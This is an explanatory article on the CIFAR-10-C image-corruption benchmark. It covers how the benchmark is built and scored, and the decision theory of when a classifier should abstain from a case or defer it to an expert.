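# The CIFAR-10-C corruption benchmark and its use in testing when a classifier should consult others

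## Image classifiers, changed inputs and second opinions

CIFAR-10-C is a public set of 950,000 small, deliberately damaged photographs. Researchers use it to measure how often image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, make mistakes when the pictures differ from the ones they learned from. Some researchers also use it to test whether a classifier does better when it can pass a hard picture to a person or another program. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) released it, alongside a larger benchmark of the same design, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 19 fixed computer procedures, called corruptions, to each of 10,000 ordinary photographs, using five strengths of each. The corruptions add effects such as blur, fog or random noise.

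### CIFAR-10

The undamaged photographs come from CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton assembled in 2009 from a much larger collection of tiny web images. It is named after their funder, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Paid students sorted the pictures, with instructions to keep an image if they would be quite likely to say the class name when asked what the main object was. The classes do not overlap. Krizhevsky specifies in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that "automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

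Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, about the size of a desktop icon. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a computer receives a picture of a frog as a list of 3,072 numbers. The makers set aside 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. A researcher fits a classifier to the training images and reports its accuracy on the test images, which were not used to fit it.

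### From pixels to a confidence

The classifier is nowadays almost always a neural network: a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps that starts from the 3,072 numbers and ends in ten raw scores, one per class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score for class $k$, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the ten values add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. A class that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the other's probability. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until the correct class gets a high probability on most of the training images.

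The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A clean photograph of a frog might get 0.97 for "frog", with the other 0.03 spread over the remaining nine classes. The formula does not guarantee that an answer given at confidence 0.97 has a 97 percent chance of being right, since a network with random internal numbers would also produce ten probabilities. A classifier has good calibration if its confidence matches its record, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives at confidence 0.8 are right. Good calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. On ten equally common classes, a program that gave every class a probability of 0.1 for every picture would have perfect calibration but would not distinguish between the classes.

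### Three ways a picture can differ from the training data

Test accuracy measures how well a classifier does on images gathered and sorted in the same way as its training images. Systems in use rarely receive only such images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, mention scans from a different hospital's machines and lane detection in a new city. Distribution shift, the general term for a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use, covers situations that have little in common.

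One kind of changed input is a damaged picture of a familiar object, such as a frog photographed in poor light that comes out speckled but is still recognizably labeled "frog". This is called covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a 2025 survey, defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P^{\text{train}}(X) \neq P^{\text{test}}(X)$, with no change in the relation between an input and its label, $P^{\text{train}}(Y|X) = P^{\text{test}}(Y|X)$. CIFAR-10-C imitates this situation by damaging pictures and keeping their original labels, whether or not a viewer could still recognize the object.

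An object of an unknown class poses a different problem, usually called semantic shift. None of the CIFAR-10 classifier's ten classes fits a bicycle, but its probabilities must still add up to 1, so it will label the bicycle as something like a ship or a horse, perhaps with high confidence. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the difference between the two problems with a system that encounters its first bicycle and a system that has to work at night among familiar objects. The difference matters for consultation because a second reader who knows the same ten class names may well recognize a frog in bad light, but can only report that none of the names fits the bicycle.

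Adversarial images are the work of an opponent. Somebody takes one picture and one classifier and searches for a tiny change that makes this classifier err. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast with ordinary damage into two formulas. For a classifier $f$, they define robustness to corruptions as an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big],$$

meaning the chance of a correct answer $y$ after a corruption $c$ drawn from a set $C$ of common ones. Adversarial robustness is a minimum,

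$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y),$$

the chance of a correct answer after the worst change $\delta$ that fits within a small budget $b$. The procedure that adds noise to a CIFAR-10-C frog knows nothing about any classifier, and every researcher who downloads the set gets the same noisy frog. An adversarial frog is made to measure, although Hendrycks and Dietterich note that such pictures occasionally fool other classifiers as well.

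Much of the literature uses "out-of-distribution" for both damaged pictures of known classes and pictures of unknown classes. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024) explicitly uses it for both. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, think this is harmful because people may believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They propose four separate meanings instead. CIFAR-10-C contains only damaged pictures of the ten known classes, so a good result on it does not show how a classifier will handle unknown classes, such as bicycles, or deliberate attacks.

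### What a system can do with a doubtful picture

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number, drawn from a normal distribution, to each of the 3,072 colour values in the frog image. In an invented but typical example, the classifier then gives "cat" a probability of 0.42, "frog" 0.36, "deer" 0.10, "bird" 0.07 and "ship" 0.01, with 0.04 left for the other five classes. On its own, the classifier wrongly answers "cat", with a confidence of 0.42.

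The system might abstain (decline to answer). Work on this option goes back to Chow in 1970, and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) distinguishes two main versions. In rejection learning, the designer sets a fixed penalty $c$ for declining and a penalty of 1 for a mistake, and the system answers only when its confidence is at least $1-c$. With $c = 0.5$, the system's confidence on the noisy frog is too low, so it gives no label. With $c = 0.7$, the threshold drops to 0.3 and the system answers "cat". In selective classification, the designer instead limits how often the system may decline. If it has to answer 90 percent of cases, a share known as its coverage, it can decline the 1,000 test pictures out of 10,000 on which it is least confident. Both versions replace some wrong answers with no answer, but they can't make the system label this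 picture "frog", and they don't account for what happens to the picture afterwards.

Deferral fills that gap by handing the picture to an expert, whose answer becomes the system's answer. The term "expert" is used loosely and can mean a doctor, an online worker, a larger model or a few lines of code that simulate a fallible person. Mozannar and Sontag describe two functions, a classifier that names the object and a rejector that decides whether to use the classifier or the expert. In practice they add an eleventh output, "defer", to the ten class outputs. A wrong final answer is penalised whether it comes from the classifier or the expert, and the designer can add a fixed penalty for each consultation. Online platforms moderate content in roughly this way, with a program removing the obvious cases and people judging the rest.

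Suppose the noisy frog goes to an expert who is right on 55 percent of pictures this noisy, and whose mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, 5 percent on each. The system adopts the expert's answer, so if the expert says "ship", the system answers "ship" and ignores the 0.36 that the classifier had placed on "frog". The choice to consult should therefore depend on both the classifier's doubt and the expert's accuracy on this picture, which varies a great deal in some experiments. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, gave their system three experts, each knowledgeable about four of the ten classes, and only one of them knew frogs. Abstaining is a special case of deferral. Mozannar and Sontag show that if the penalty for consulting is the same whatever the expert says, the deferral problem becomes the rejection problem.

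A system can also combine the two opinions. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe a method by Kerrigan and colleagues that does so with Bayes' rule. The designer first tabulates how often the person says $h$ when the true class is $y$, and calls that share $c_{y,h}$. If the classifier gives class $y$ the probability $f_y(x)$ and the person then says $h$, the combined probability is

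$$P(y \mid h, x) = \frac{c_{y,h}\, f_y(x)}{\sum_{y'} c_{y',h}\, f_{y'}(x)}.$$

With the same 55-percent expert, the answer "frog" gives the frog class a weight of 0.55 × 0.36 = 0.198, and all the other classes together get 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.032. The combined probability of "frog" is 0.198 / 0.230, or about 0.86, well above the classifier's 0.36 and the expert's 0.55. If the expert says "ship", the probability of "ship" rises only to 0.10 and "cat" stays ahead at 0.38, so the system answers "cat", whereas deferral would have given "ship". Both answers are wrong, but in the combined system the expert's guess does not determine the answer by itself.

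The formula assumes that, among pictures with the same true class, the person's answers are unrelated to the classifier's probabilities. The same speckles in a picture may mislead both the person and the classifier, in which case the figure of 0.86 is unreliable. Combining the two also takes some of the person's time for every picture it is used on. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, observe that most methods for joint decisions don't account for this time, whereas work on deferral usually does.

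In the most common arrangement in practice, a person such as a radiologist looks at a program's output and then makes every decision, so the design problem is what to show them. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) distinguishes this from deferral. Its system controls what information the person gets, whereas a deferral system assigns the decision itself to either the person or the program.

### The trouble with clean pictures

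The goal of deferring and combining is complementarity, meaning that a person and a model do better together than either does alone. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images leave little room for this. Wide residual networks had brought the error rate down to 4 percent by 2016, and by 2021 the best published figure was 0.5 percent, or about 50 of the 10,000 test images. An infallible expert who received exactly those 50 images would raise accuracy by half a percentage point.

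Researchers still run deferral experiments on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They often take human answers from CIFAR-10H, which pairs every test image with labels from 2,571 online workers (*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, 2026). *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) bases simulated experts, whose skill changes over time, on those workers' accuracy curves. Dang and colleagues also used the CIFAR-10H labels, but they tested their system on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 2, the second mildest of five levels. They say they did this to "make expert consultation meaningful". At first glance, this seems to weaken the classifier until help is bound to look good.

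## How CIFAR-10-C is made and scored

CIFAR-10-C has 95 conditions, each applying one corruption at one severity. Dang and colleagues chose Gaussian noise at severity 2. Whether this is a fair test of consultation depends partly on how strong the noise is. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the corruptions for ImageNet-C, which applies them to photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C uses the same procedures with mostly milder settings.

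### The corruptions

The 15 main corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital damage. The table's descriptions of what each one imitates follow Hendrycks and Dietterich. The settings come from YAMLE, a software library with an adapted copy of their code, with the motion blur rewritten.

| Family | Corruption | What it imitates | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
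| Noise | Gaussian noise | grain in poor light | σ = 0.04 | σ = 0.10 |
| Noise | Shot noise | grain from light arriving in separate particles | 500 particles at full brightness | 50 particles |
| Noise | Impulse noise | bit errors | 1% of colour values replaced | 7% replaced |
| Blur | Defocus blur | a lens out of focus | disc radius 0.3 pixels | 1.5 pixels |
| Blur | Glass blur | frosted glass | one round of pixel swaps | two rounds |
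| Blur | Motion blur | a fast-moving camera | streak width 1 pixel | 2.5 pixels |
| Blur | Zoom blur | a camera rushing towards the object | copies enlarged by up to 5% | up to 25% |
| Weather | Snow | falling snow | 5% whitening, plus flakes | 20% whitening, plus flakes |
| Weather | Frost | ice crystals on the lens | frost picture at 20% strength | 45% strength |
| Weather | Fog | fog | cloud strength 0.2 | 1.5 |
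| Weather | Brightness | changing daylight | brightness + 0.05 | + 0.30 |
| Digital | Contrast | lighting and the object's own colour | 75% of contrast kept | 15% kept |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | small regions stretched or squeezed | displacement strength 0 | 3.2 |
| Digital | Pixelation | a low-resolution picture, enlarged | reduced to 30 × 30 pixels | 20 × 20 pixels |
| Digital | JPEG | lossy file compression | quality 80 | quality 40 |

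The noise corruptions change each colour value separately. For shot noise, the program treats a value as an amount of light and draws a random photon count from a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. At severity 5, full brightness corresponds to 50 photons. A mid-grey value of 0.5 then has an expected count of 25, give or take 5, so it varies by about 0.1. A dark value of 0.1 varies by only about 0.045. Impulse noise leaves most values unchanged and sets the rest to zero or full brightness.

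Blurs mix each pixel with its neighbours. Defocus blur averages over a small disc, but the images are only 32 pixels wide, so the disc is scaled down until it covers a single pixel at the three mildest severities. All the blur at those levels comes from an extra step that smooths the disc's edge.

The weather effects mostly lay something over the picture. To draw fog, the program fills a grid from coarse to fine, setting each midpoint to the average of the points around it plus a random offset. The offsets shrink as the grid gets finer. This produces a patchy cloud that is different for every picture. The program adds the cloud and then scales the picture back into range. At severity 5, a picture that contains full white keeps about 40 percent of its original contrast.

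Contrast is the simplest corruption in the digital family. It moves every pixel value towards the picture's average for that colour, so at severity 5 a value 0.40 above the average ends up 0.06 above it.

Hendrycks and Dietterich added four more corruptions for validation, one per family, so researchers can tune their methods on these and save the main 15 for the final test. Speckle noise resembles Gaussian noise but is stronger in brighter pixels. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, giving distant ones less weight. Spatter puts water on the picture at severities 1 to 3 and mud at 4 and 5. Saturate makes the colours weaker or stronger.

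### Gaussian noise step by step

The program first divides each of the 3,072 colour values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. It then adds the random draws, which have mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and clips the sums, which means that it replaces anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1. Finally it multiplies by 255 again:

$$\tilde{x}_i = 255 \cdot \min\!\Big(1,\ \max\!\big(0,\ \tfrac{x_i}{255} + \sigma z_i\big)\Big), \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

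The files store each result as an 8-bit whole number. For severities 1 to 5, σ is 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10. *ReduNet* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same five values, taken from Hendrycks and Dietterich, in a noise experiment.

A sky-blue pixel with red 120, green 200 and blue 250 has values of 0.471, 0.784 and 0.980 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the three random draws at severity 2 are +0.051, −0.082 and +0.034, the sums are 0.522, 0.702 and 1.014, and clipping reduces the last to 1. The stored pixel has red 133, green 179 and blue 255, a slightly different light blue. At this severity, σ is about 15 steps on the 255-step scale. Before clipping, about two thirds of the values in a picture change by less than that, and about one in twenty changes by more than 30.

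The size of the whole disturbance is the distance between the clean and the noisy picture, treated as two points with 3,072 coordinates. Each coordinate contributes σ² on average to the squared distance, so the typical distance is

$$\sigma\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4\,\sigma,$$

or 3.3 at severity 2 and 5.5 at severity 5, ignoring clipping. With so many independent draws, the high and low ones nearly balance out, and the distance varies by only about 1 percent from one noisy picture to the next.

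A disturbance of 5.5 is far larger than an adversarial one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explained the difference using a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. Suppose it errs on 1 percent of the noisy versions of a picture at σ = 0.1. A standard normal draw falls below −2.33 in 1 percent of cases, so the boundary must lie 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, from the clean picture. A typical noisy version is more than 20 times as far away, but almost all of its noise runs parallel to the boundary, whereas an adversarial disturbance points directly at it. Ford and colleagues found that real neural networks approximately followed the same relation between error rate in noise and distance to the boundary.

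Engineers often express noise in decibels instead. The peak signal-to-noise ratio compares the square of the largest possible value, here 1, with the average squared noise:

$$10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = -20\log_{10}\sigma.$$

Before clipping, this gives about 24 decibels at severity 2 and 20 at severity 5. Higher numbers mean a cleaner picture.

ImageNet-C has much stronger noise. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) lists its five values of σ as 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C therefore falls between the two mildest levels in ImageNet-C, where severity 5 is about 8 decibels. The likely reason is that an ImageNet picture of the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, and the more pixels an object covers, the more noise a viewer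 or a network can average away.

### The files

ImageNet-C pictures have some compression damage on top of the named corruption, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved them as lightly compressed JPEG files. Ford and colleagues trained a network with Gaussian noise and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It classified 57 percent of the pictures correctly when they added the noise in the computer's memory, but only 10 percent when they used the downloaded, compressed files. The network classified one picture as a space shuttle with 99 percent confidence before compression and as a submarine afterward, although a person can hardly see the difference.

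CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem because its files store the colour values without compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, offer it as a 2.9-gigabyte download. Each corruption has its own file, such as "fog.npy", which holds 50,000 pictures. These are the 10,000 test images at severity 1, followed by the same images at severity 2, and so on up to severity 5. A separate file, "labels.npy", gives the correct classes for all the pictures. The 950,000 pictures show only 10,000 different scenes, each 95 times, so they provide much less independent evidence than 950,000 different scenes would.

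Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer stored pictures to corruptions that each researcher computes afresh, because everyone then tests on identical images. They state this preference in the instructions for their code, which Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)* reproduces, and suggest CIFAR-10-C for quick experiments. In an older version, they also warned that improvements on CIFAR-10-C may be much less indicative of improvements on ImageNet-C.

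### The scores

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, errs on 56.5 percent of the brightened ImageNet-C pictures and on 92.3 percent of those with impulse noise, averaged over the five severities. To put corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by AlexNet's. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

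$$\text{CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100 percent by definition, and lower scores are better. AlexNet is a convenient baseline, and the benchmark paper notes that any other would do.

A classifier can get a good mCE simply by being accurate on everything, clean pictures included. The relative corruption error therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

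$$\text{Relative CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

A classifier can do better than AlexNet on corruption error but worse on relative corruption error. On clean ImageNet pictures, the error rate is 43.5 percent for AlexNet and 23.9 percent for ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015. Under Gaussian noise, averaged over the severities, these rates rise to 88.6 percent and about 71 percent. ResNet-50's corruption error is therefore 71 / 88.6, or 80 percent. But the noise added about 47 points to its error rate and only 45 to AlexNet's, so its relative corruption error is 104 percent.

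The same thing happened across the whole benchmark, where ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 percent and a relative mCE of 105.0 percent. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the newer networks did better on damaged pictures mainly because they did better on all pictures. But ResNeXt-101, a later and larger relative of ResNet, brought the relative mCE down to 80.1 percent.

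The relative score makes sense only alongside the clean error rate. A program that guesses at random would have a relative corruption error of zero, because corruption does not make its guesses less accurate.

Experiments on CIFAR-10-C often leave AlexNet out and report plain accuracy, averaged over corruptions and severities. Ford and colleagues did this, and so did Weights & Biases' *Tent Example*, a comparison of ways to adapt a classifier while it is being tested. Hard corruptions count for more in a plain average. The ordinary network that Ford and colleagues tested got 94.0 percent of the brightened pictures right but only 51.1 percent of the glass-blurred ones, so it made about eight times as many errors on glass blur.

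Two such averages may also cover different corruptions. For their overall CIFAR-10-C figure, Ford and colleagues averaged over 15 corruptions, but they left out Gaussian noise and frost and included speckle noise and Gaussian blur from the validation set. A deferral experiment on one corruption at one severity avoids these complications but covers only one of the 95 conditions.

### The rule about training

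Hendrycks and Dietterich want the benchmark to measure how classifiers cope with corruptions they have not met before. They ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. Training with cropping, mirroring and other distortions, such as uniform noise, is allowed. They worry that a classifier trained on the test corruptions will look more robust than it is, and they cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough to help with other blurs. The rule also matters for consultation, because a classifier trained on the test corruptions makes fewer mistakes on them and leaves an expert less to correct.

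It is not always clear which training methods are allowed. Rusak and colleagues give the example of AugMix, a training method whose designers deliberately left out operations such as changes of contrast and brightness. They kept posterize, which reduces the number of colours and produces images that look much like JPEG damage. Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on speckle noise, which belongs to the validation set. It reached 46.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2 percent for the standard network, but speckle noise is closely related to the three noises in the test.

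They put results in brackets when the test corruption had been part of the training. They also reported accuracy without the noise family, on only the blur, weather and digital corruptions. Training on Gaussian noise raised this accuracy from 42.3 to 47.1 percent, so in this case training on one corruption helped with others.

### What severity does not mean

The severity number ranks the settings of a single corruption, and the steps between them are uneven. For Gaussian noise, the average squared noise more than doubles from severity 1 to severity 2 but grows by less than a quarter from severity 4 to severity 5. Some corruptions also change in kind as severity rises. In YAMLE's settings, saturate drains the colours at severities 1 and 2 and strengthens them from severity 3 on. The elastic transformation at severity 1 only tilts and shifts the whole picture, more strongly than at severity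 5, and does no local stretching.

Accuracy also falls unevenly as severity rises. On fog, the ordinary network of Ford and colleagues classified 94.9 percent of pictures correctly at severity 1, 91.7 percent at severity 4, and only 76.6 percent at severity 5. The drop from severity 4 to 5 was almost five times the drop from severity 1 to 4.

The same severity level is also harder for some corruptions than for others. At severity 5, the same network's accuracy was 85.7 percent on low-contrast pictures, nine points higher than on fog. At severity 2, its accuracy on fog was 94.8 percent, against about 95 percent on clean pictures, so an expert would have had as little to add as on the original test set. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, the choice of Gaussian noise therefore matters at least as much as the choice of severity 2.

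A different criticism concerns averages over many corruptions. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, argue that some corruptions largely measure the same thing, so that an average counts it several times. To measure overlap between corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train three copies of one network: $m_1$ with $c_1$ in its training data, $m_2$ with $c_2$, and a standard copy on clean pictures only. The robustness $R_c^m$ of a copy $m$ is its accuracy on corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. The overlapping score is

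$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction measures how much of the benefit of training on one corruption a network gets by training on the other instead. If training on blur raises robustness to blur from 0.5 to 0.9, and training on noise raises it from 0.5 to 0.7, the fraction for blur is one half. A score of 1 means complete overlap and 0 means none.

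Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of the 15 main corruptions on a 100-class part of ImageNet. The three noises overlapped strongly with each other, and noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG, which all damage fine texture, overlapped significantly. They then compared a standard network with four that other researchers had made robust to corruptions. The robust networks' corruption error was 10 to 22 points lower on the noises, blurs and pixelation, but only 5 to 10 points lower on the other seven corruptions. Laugros and colleagues see no reason why coping with several kinds of blur should count for more than coping with changes in lighting.

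Results published by Ford and colleagues show that a network's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C can rise without the network becoming more robust in general. Training with Gaussian noise of σ up to 0.1 raised their network's average from 76.3 to 81.2 percent, but the whole gain came from the three other types of noise in the average. Over the remaining 12 corruptions, accuracy fell from 80.7 to 79.4 percent, and on low-contrast pictures it fell from 92.2 to 58.9 percent.

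The benchmark also has gaps. Laugros and colleagues found two simple kinds of damage that had no overlap with any of the 15 corruptions: a plain border around the picture, and a plain square that hides part of it. Three of the four robust networks did worse than the standard network on both. DeepAugment, the robust network with the largest gain on noises and blurs, had a corruption error of 72 percent on pictures with the square, compared with 63 percent for the standard network.

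## Theory: when handing a case over lowers the expected loss

In decision theory, a classifier should hand an image to an expert when the expected loss of asking is lower than that of using the classifier's own answer. A drop in the classifier's accuracy is not enough to justify asking, because the expert may be even less accurate and asking adds a loss of its own. The earliest version of this comparison did not include an expert.

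### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, which were often damaged by worn printing or device noise. Chow worked out when the machine should reject a character instead of naming it.

Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the true probability that picture $x$ belongs to class $k$, given everything the picture shows. A classifier's probabilities are estimates of these numbers. With the penalties described earlier, 1 for a mistake and $c$ for abstaining, answering $k$ has an expected loss of $1-\eta_k(x)$, so abstaining is cheaper than even the best answer when

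$$\max_k \eta_k(x) < 1 - c.$$

The rule depends only on which side of the threshold a picture's top probability falls. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the example of $c = 0.2$, where the system answers at a top probability of either 0.88 or 0.96. An imperfectly calibrated classifier can therefore abstain on exactly the right pictures, provided the errors in its probabilities don't move any picture across the threshold.

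In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with $c$. Suppose that lowering $c$ from 0.20 to 0.19 makes the system reject another 1 percent of all pictures. The classifier had a 19 to 20 percent chance of getting each of these wrong, so errors fall by about 0.2 percent of all pictures. Adding up such steps gives the error rate without any need for correct labels. However, the calculation requires true probabilities, and noise can make a classifier's confidence a poor estimate of them.

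### The deferral rule

An expert can be wrong, so the expected loss from asking varies with the picture. Write $a(x)$ for the chance that the classifier's answer to picture $x$ is right, $e(x)$ for the chance that the expert's answer is right, and $c$ for the consultation cost. Keeping the picture has an expected loss of $1-a(x)$, and handing it over has an expected loss of $1-e(x)+c$. Handing over is therefore better when

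$$e(x) - c > a(x).$$

Mozannar and Sontag proved the version without a consultation cost. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) added the cost in a study of cascades, in which a model that uses little compute passes some of its cases to one that uses more. The paper also showed that, under mild conditions, limiting the share of deferred cases leads to the same kind of rule. A hospital whose radiologists can read only 10 percent of the scans could raise $c$ until the rule sends them 10 percent.

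Missing a tumour may be a far worse mistake than raising a false alarm. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state that, for any measure of loss, the classifier should defer if its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least $c$.

With mistakes costing 1, the best possible rule improves on the classifier alone by

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ e(x) - c - a(x)\big)\big].$$

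The system classifies a picture itself when asking the expert would not lower the expected loss, so such pictures add nothing to this average. A wrong decision raises the expected loss by the difference between the two sides of the rule, so mistakes do little harm when the two sides are nearly equal.

If the expert is always right, $e(x)$ is 1 everywhere and the system should ask whenever $a(x)$ is below $1-c$, which is Chow's rule. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that the classifier's chance of being right is also enough to decide when to ask a fallible expert, as long as the expert is equally reliable on every picture. For example, if the expert is right 90 percent of the time and asking adds 0.05 to the loss, the system should ask whenever $a(x)$ is below 0.85.

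A real expert's reliability is rarely so even, and it can change during a single day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a mammography workshop in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7 percent of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning. In that case, the rule must use the expert's chance of being right at the time of asking.

### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

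A hypothetical expert is right 95 percent of the time on four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 10 percent of the time, the same as guessing, on the other six. The expert's overall accuracy is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 44 percent. Asking the expert adds 0.05 to the loss. The table compares three policies for two classifiers, each of which is equally likely to be right on any picture.

| Whom the system asks | Accuracy with a 95% classifier | Loss | Accuracy with a 70% classifier | Loss |
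|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95% | 0.05 | 70% | 0.30 |
| The expert, on the four classes | 95% | 0.07 | 80% | 0.22 |
| The expert, on every picture | 44% | 0.61 | 44% | 0.61 |

On the four classes, the expert's side of the rule is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. This is less than the better classifier's accuracy of 0.95, so that classifier should never ask. It is more than the weaker classifier's accuracy of 0.70, so that classifier should ask on these classes. Doing so raises its overall accuracy from 70 percent to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 80 percent, although the expert's own overall accuracy is only 44 percent. The loss is then 0.20 for mistakes plus 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 for consultations.

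Consulting a more accurate expert can also raise the expected loss. Suppose that, on every picture, the classifier has a 95 percent chance of being right and the expert has a 98 percent chance. If each consultation adds 0.05 to the loss, handing a case over raises the expected loss, because the expert lowers the chance of error by only 0.03.

The example assumes that the system can detect whether a picture belongs to one of the four classes, even when it can't identify which one. If it couldn't, the expert's estimated chance of being right would be 44 percent for every picture, and asking would never lower the expected loss. For the 70-percent classifier, asking lowers the expected loss only when the probability that the picture belongs to one of the four classes is above about 76 percent.

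For the noisy frog from the beginning, the classifier gave "cat" a probability of 0.42, "frog" 0.36, "deer" 0.10 and "bird" 0.07. If these probabilities are accurate, whether the system should ask depends on which four classes the expert knows, even though the classifier's confidence is 0.42 either way. If they are bird, cat, deer and frog, the expert has a 91 percent chance of being right, and the system should ask. If they are the four vehicle classes, the chance is at most 14 percent, and the system should answer "cat" itself.

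Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ImageNet. Their first model was trained on all the classes, and their second, a larger network, was trained on all the dog pictures and a varying share of the others. When that share was 100 percent, a rule based on both models' confidence did little better than one based on the first model's confidence alone. When it was only 4 or 2 percent, the second model specialized in dogs, and the rule based on both models' confidence did clearly better.

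That comparison required running the second model on every picture, which a cascade is meant to avoid. They therefore trained a small network to predict from the first model's outputs whether the second would do better. Deferring based on this network's predictions also beat deferring based on the first model's confidence, especially when the system deferred few pictures.

### The ceiling on clean pictures

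Suppose a classifier has a 95 percent chance of being right on every picture, each mistake adds 1 to the loss, and asking a perfect expert adds 0.05. Sending every picture to the expert removes all the mistakes but leaves the expected loss unchanged at 0.05 per picture. A fallible expert would increase it.

Real classifiers are surer of some pictures than of others, so asking selectively can still help. The most any system could gain comes from sending a perfect expert exactly the pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Each one saves $1-c$, so

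$$G \le (1-c) \times \text{the classifier's error rate}.$$

At 95 percent accuracy and a cost of 0.05, the ceiling is 0.0475. For the best CIFAR-10 classifiers of 2021, which had an error rate of 0.5 percent, it is less than 0.005. Tests on clean pictures can still reveal a system that asks far too often, like the one in the last row of the table, but they can hardly distinguish a system that asks at the right times from one that never asks.

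Mozannar and Sontag's results on clean pictures illustrate how small the gain from deferring can be. Their simulated expert drew its answers from the CIFAR-10H labels and was right about 95.2 percent of the time. Their system reached an accuracy of 96.3 percent, compared with 95.1 percent for a method that estimates the classifier's and the expert's confidence separately and compares them. However, their system deferred 48 percent of the pictures and the other only 21 percent, with no penalty for consulting. With a penalty of 0.05 per consultation, their system would have had the higher loss, about 0.061 against 0.059. Neither system was trained with such a penalty, so this doesn't establish which method is better, but even a small penalty can outweigh the difference in accuracy.

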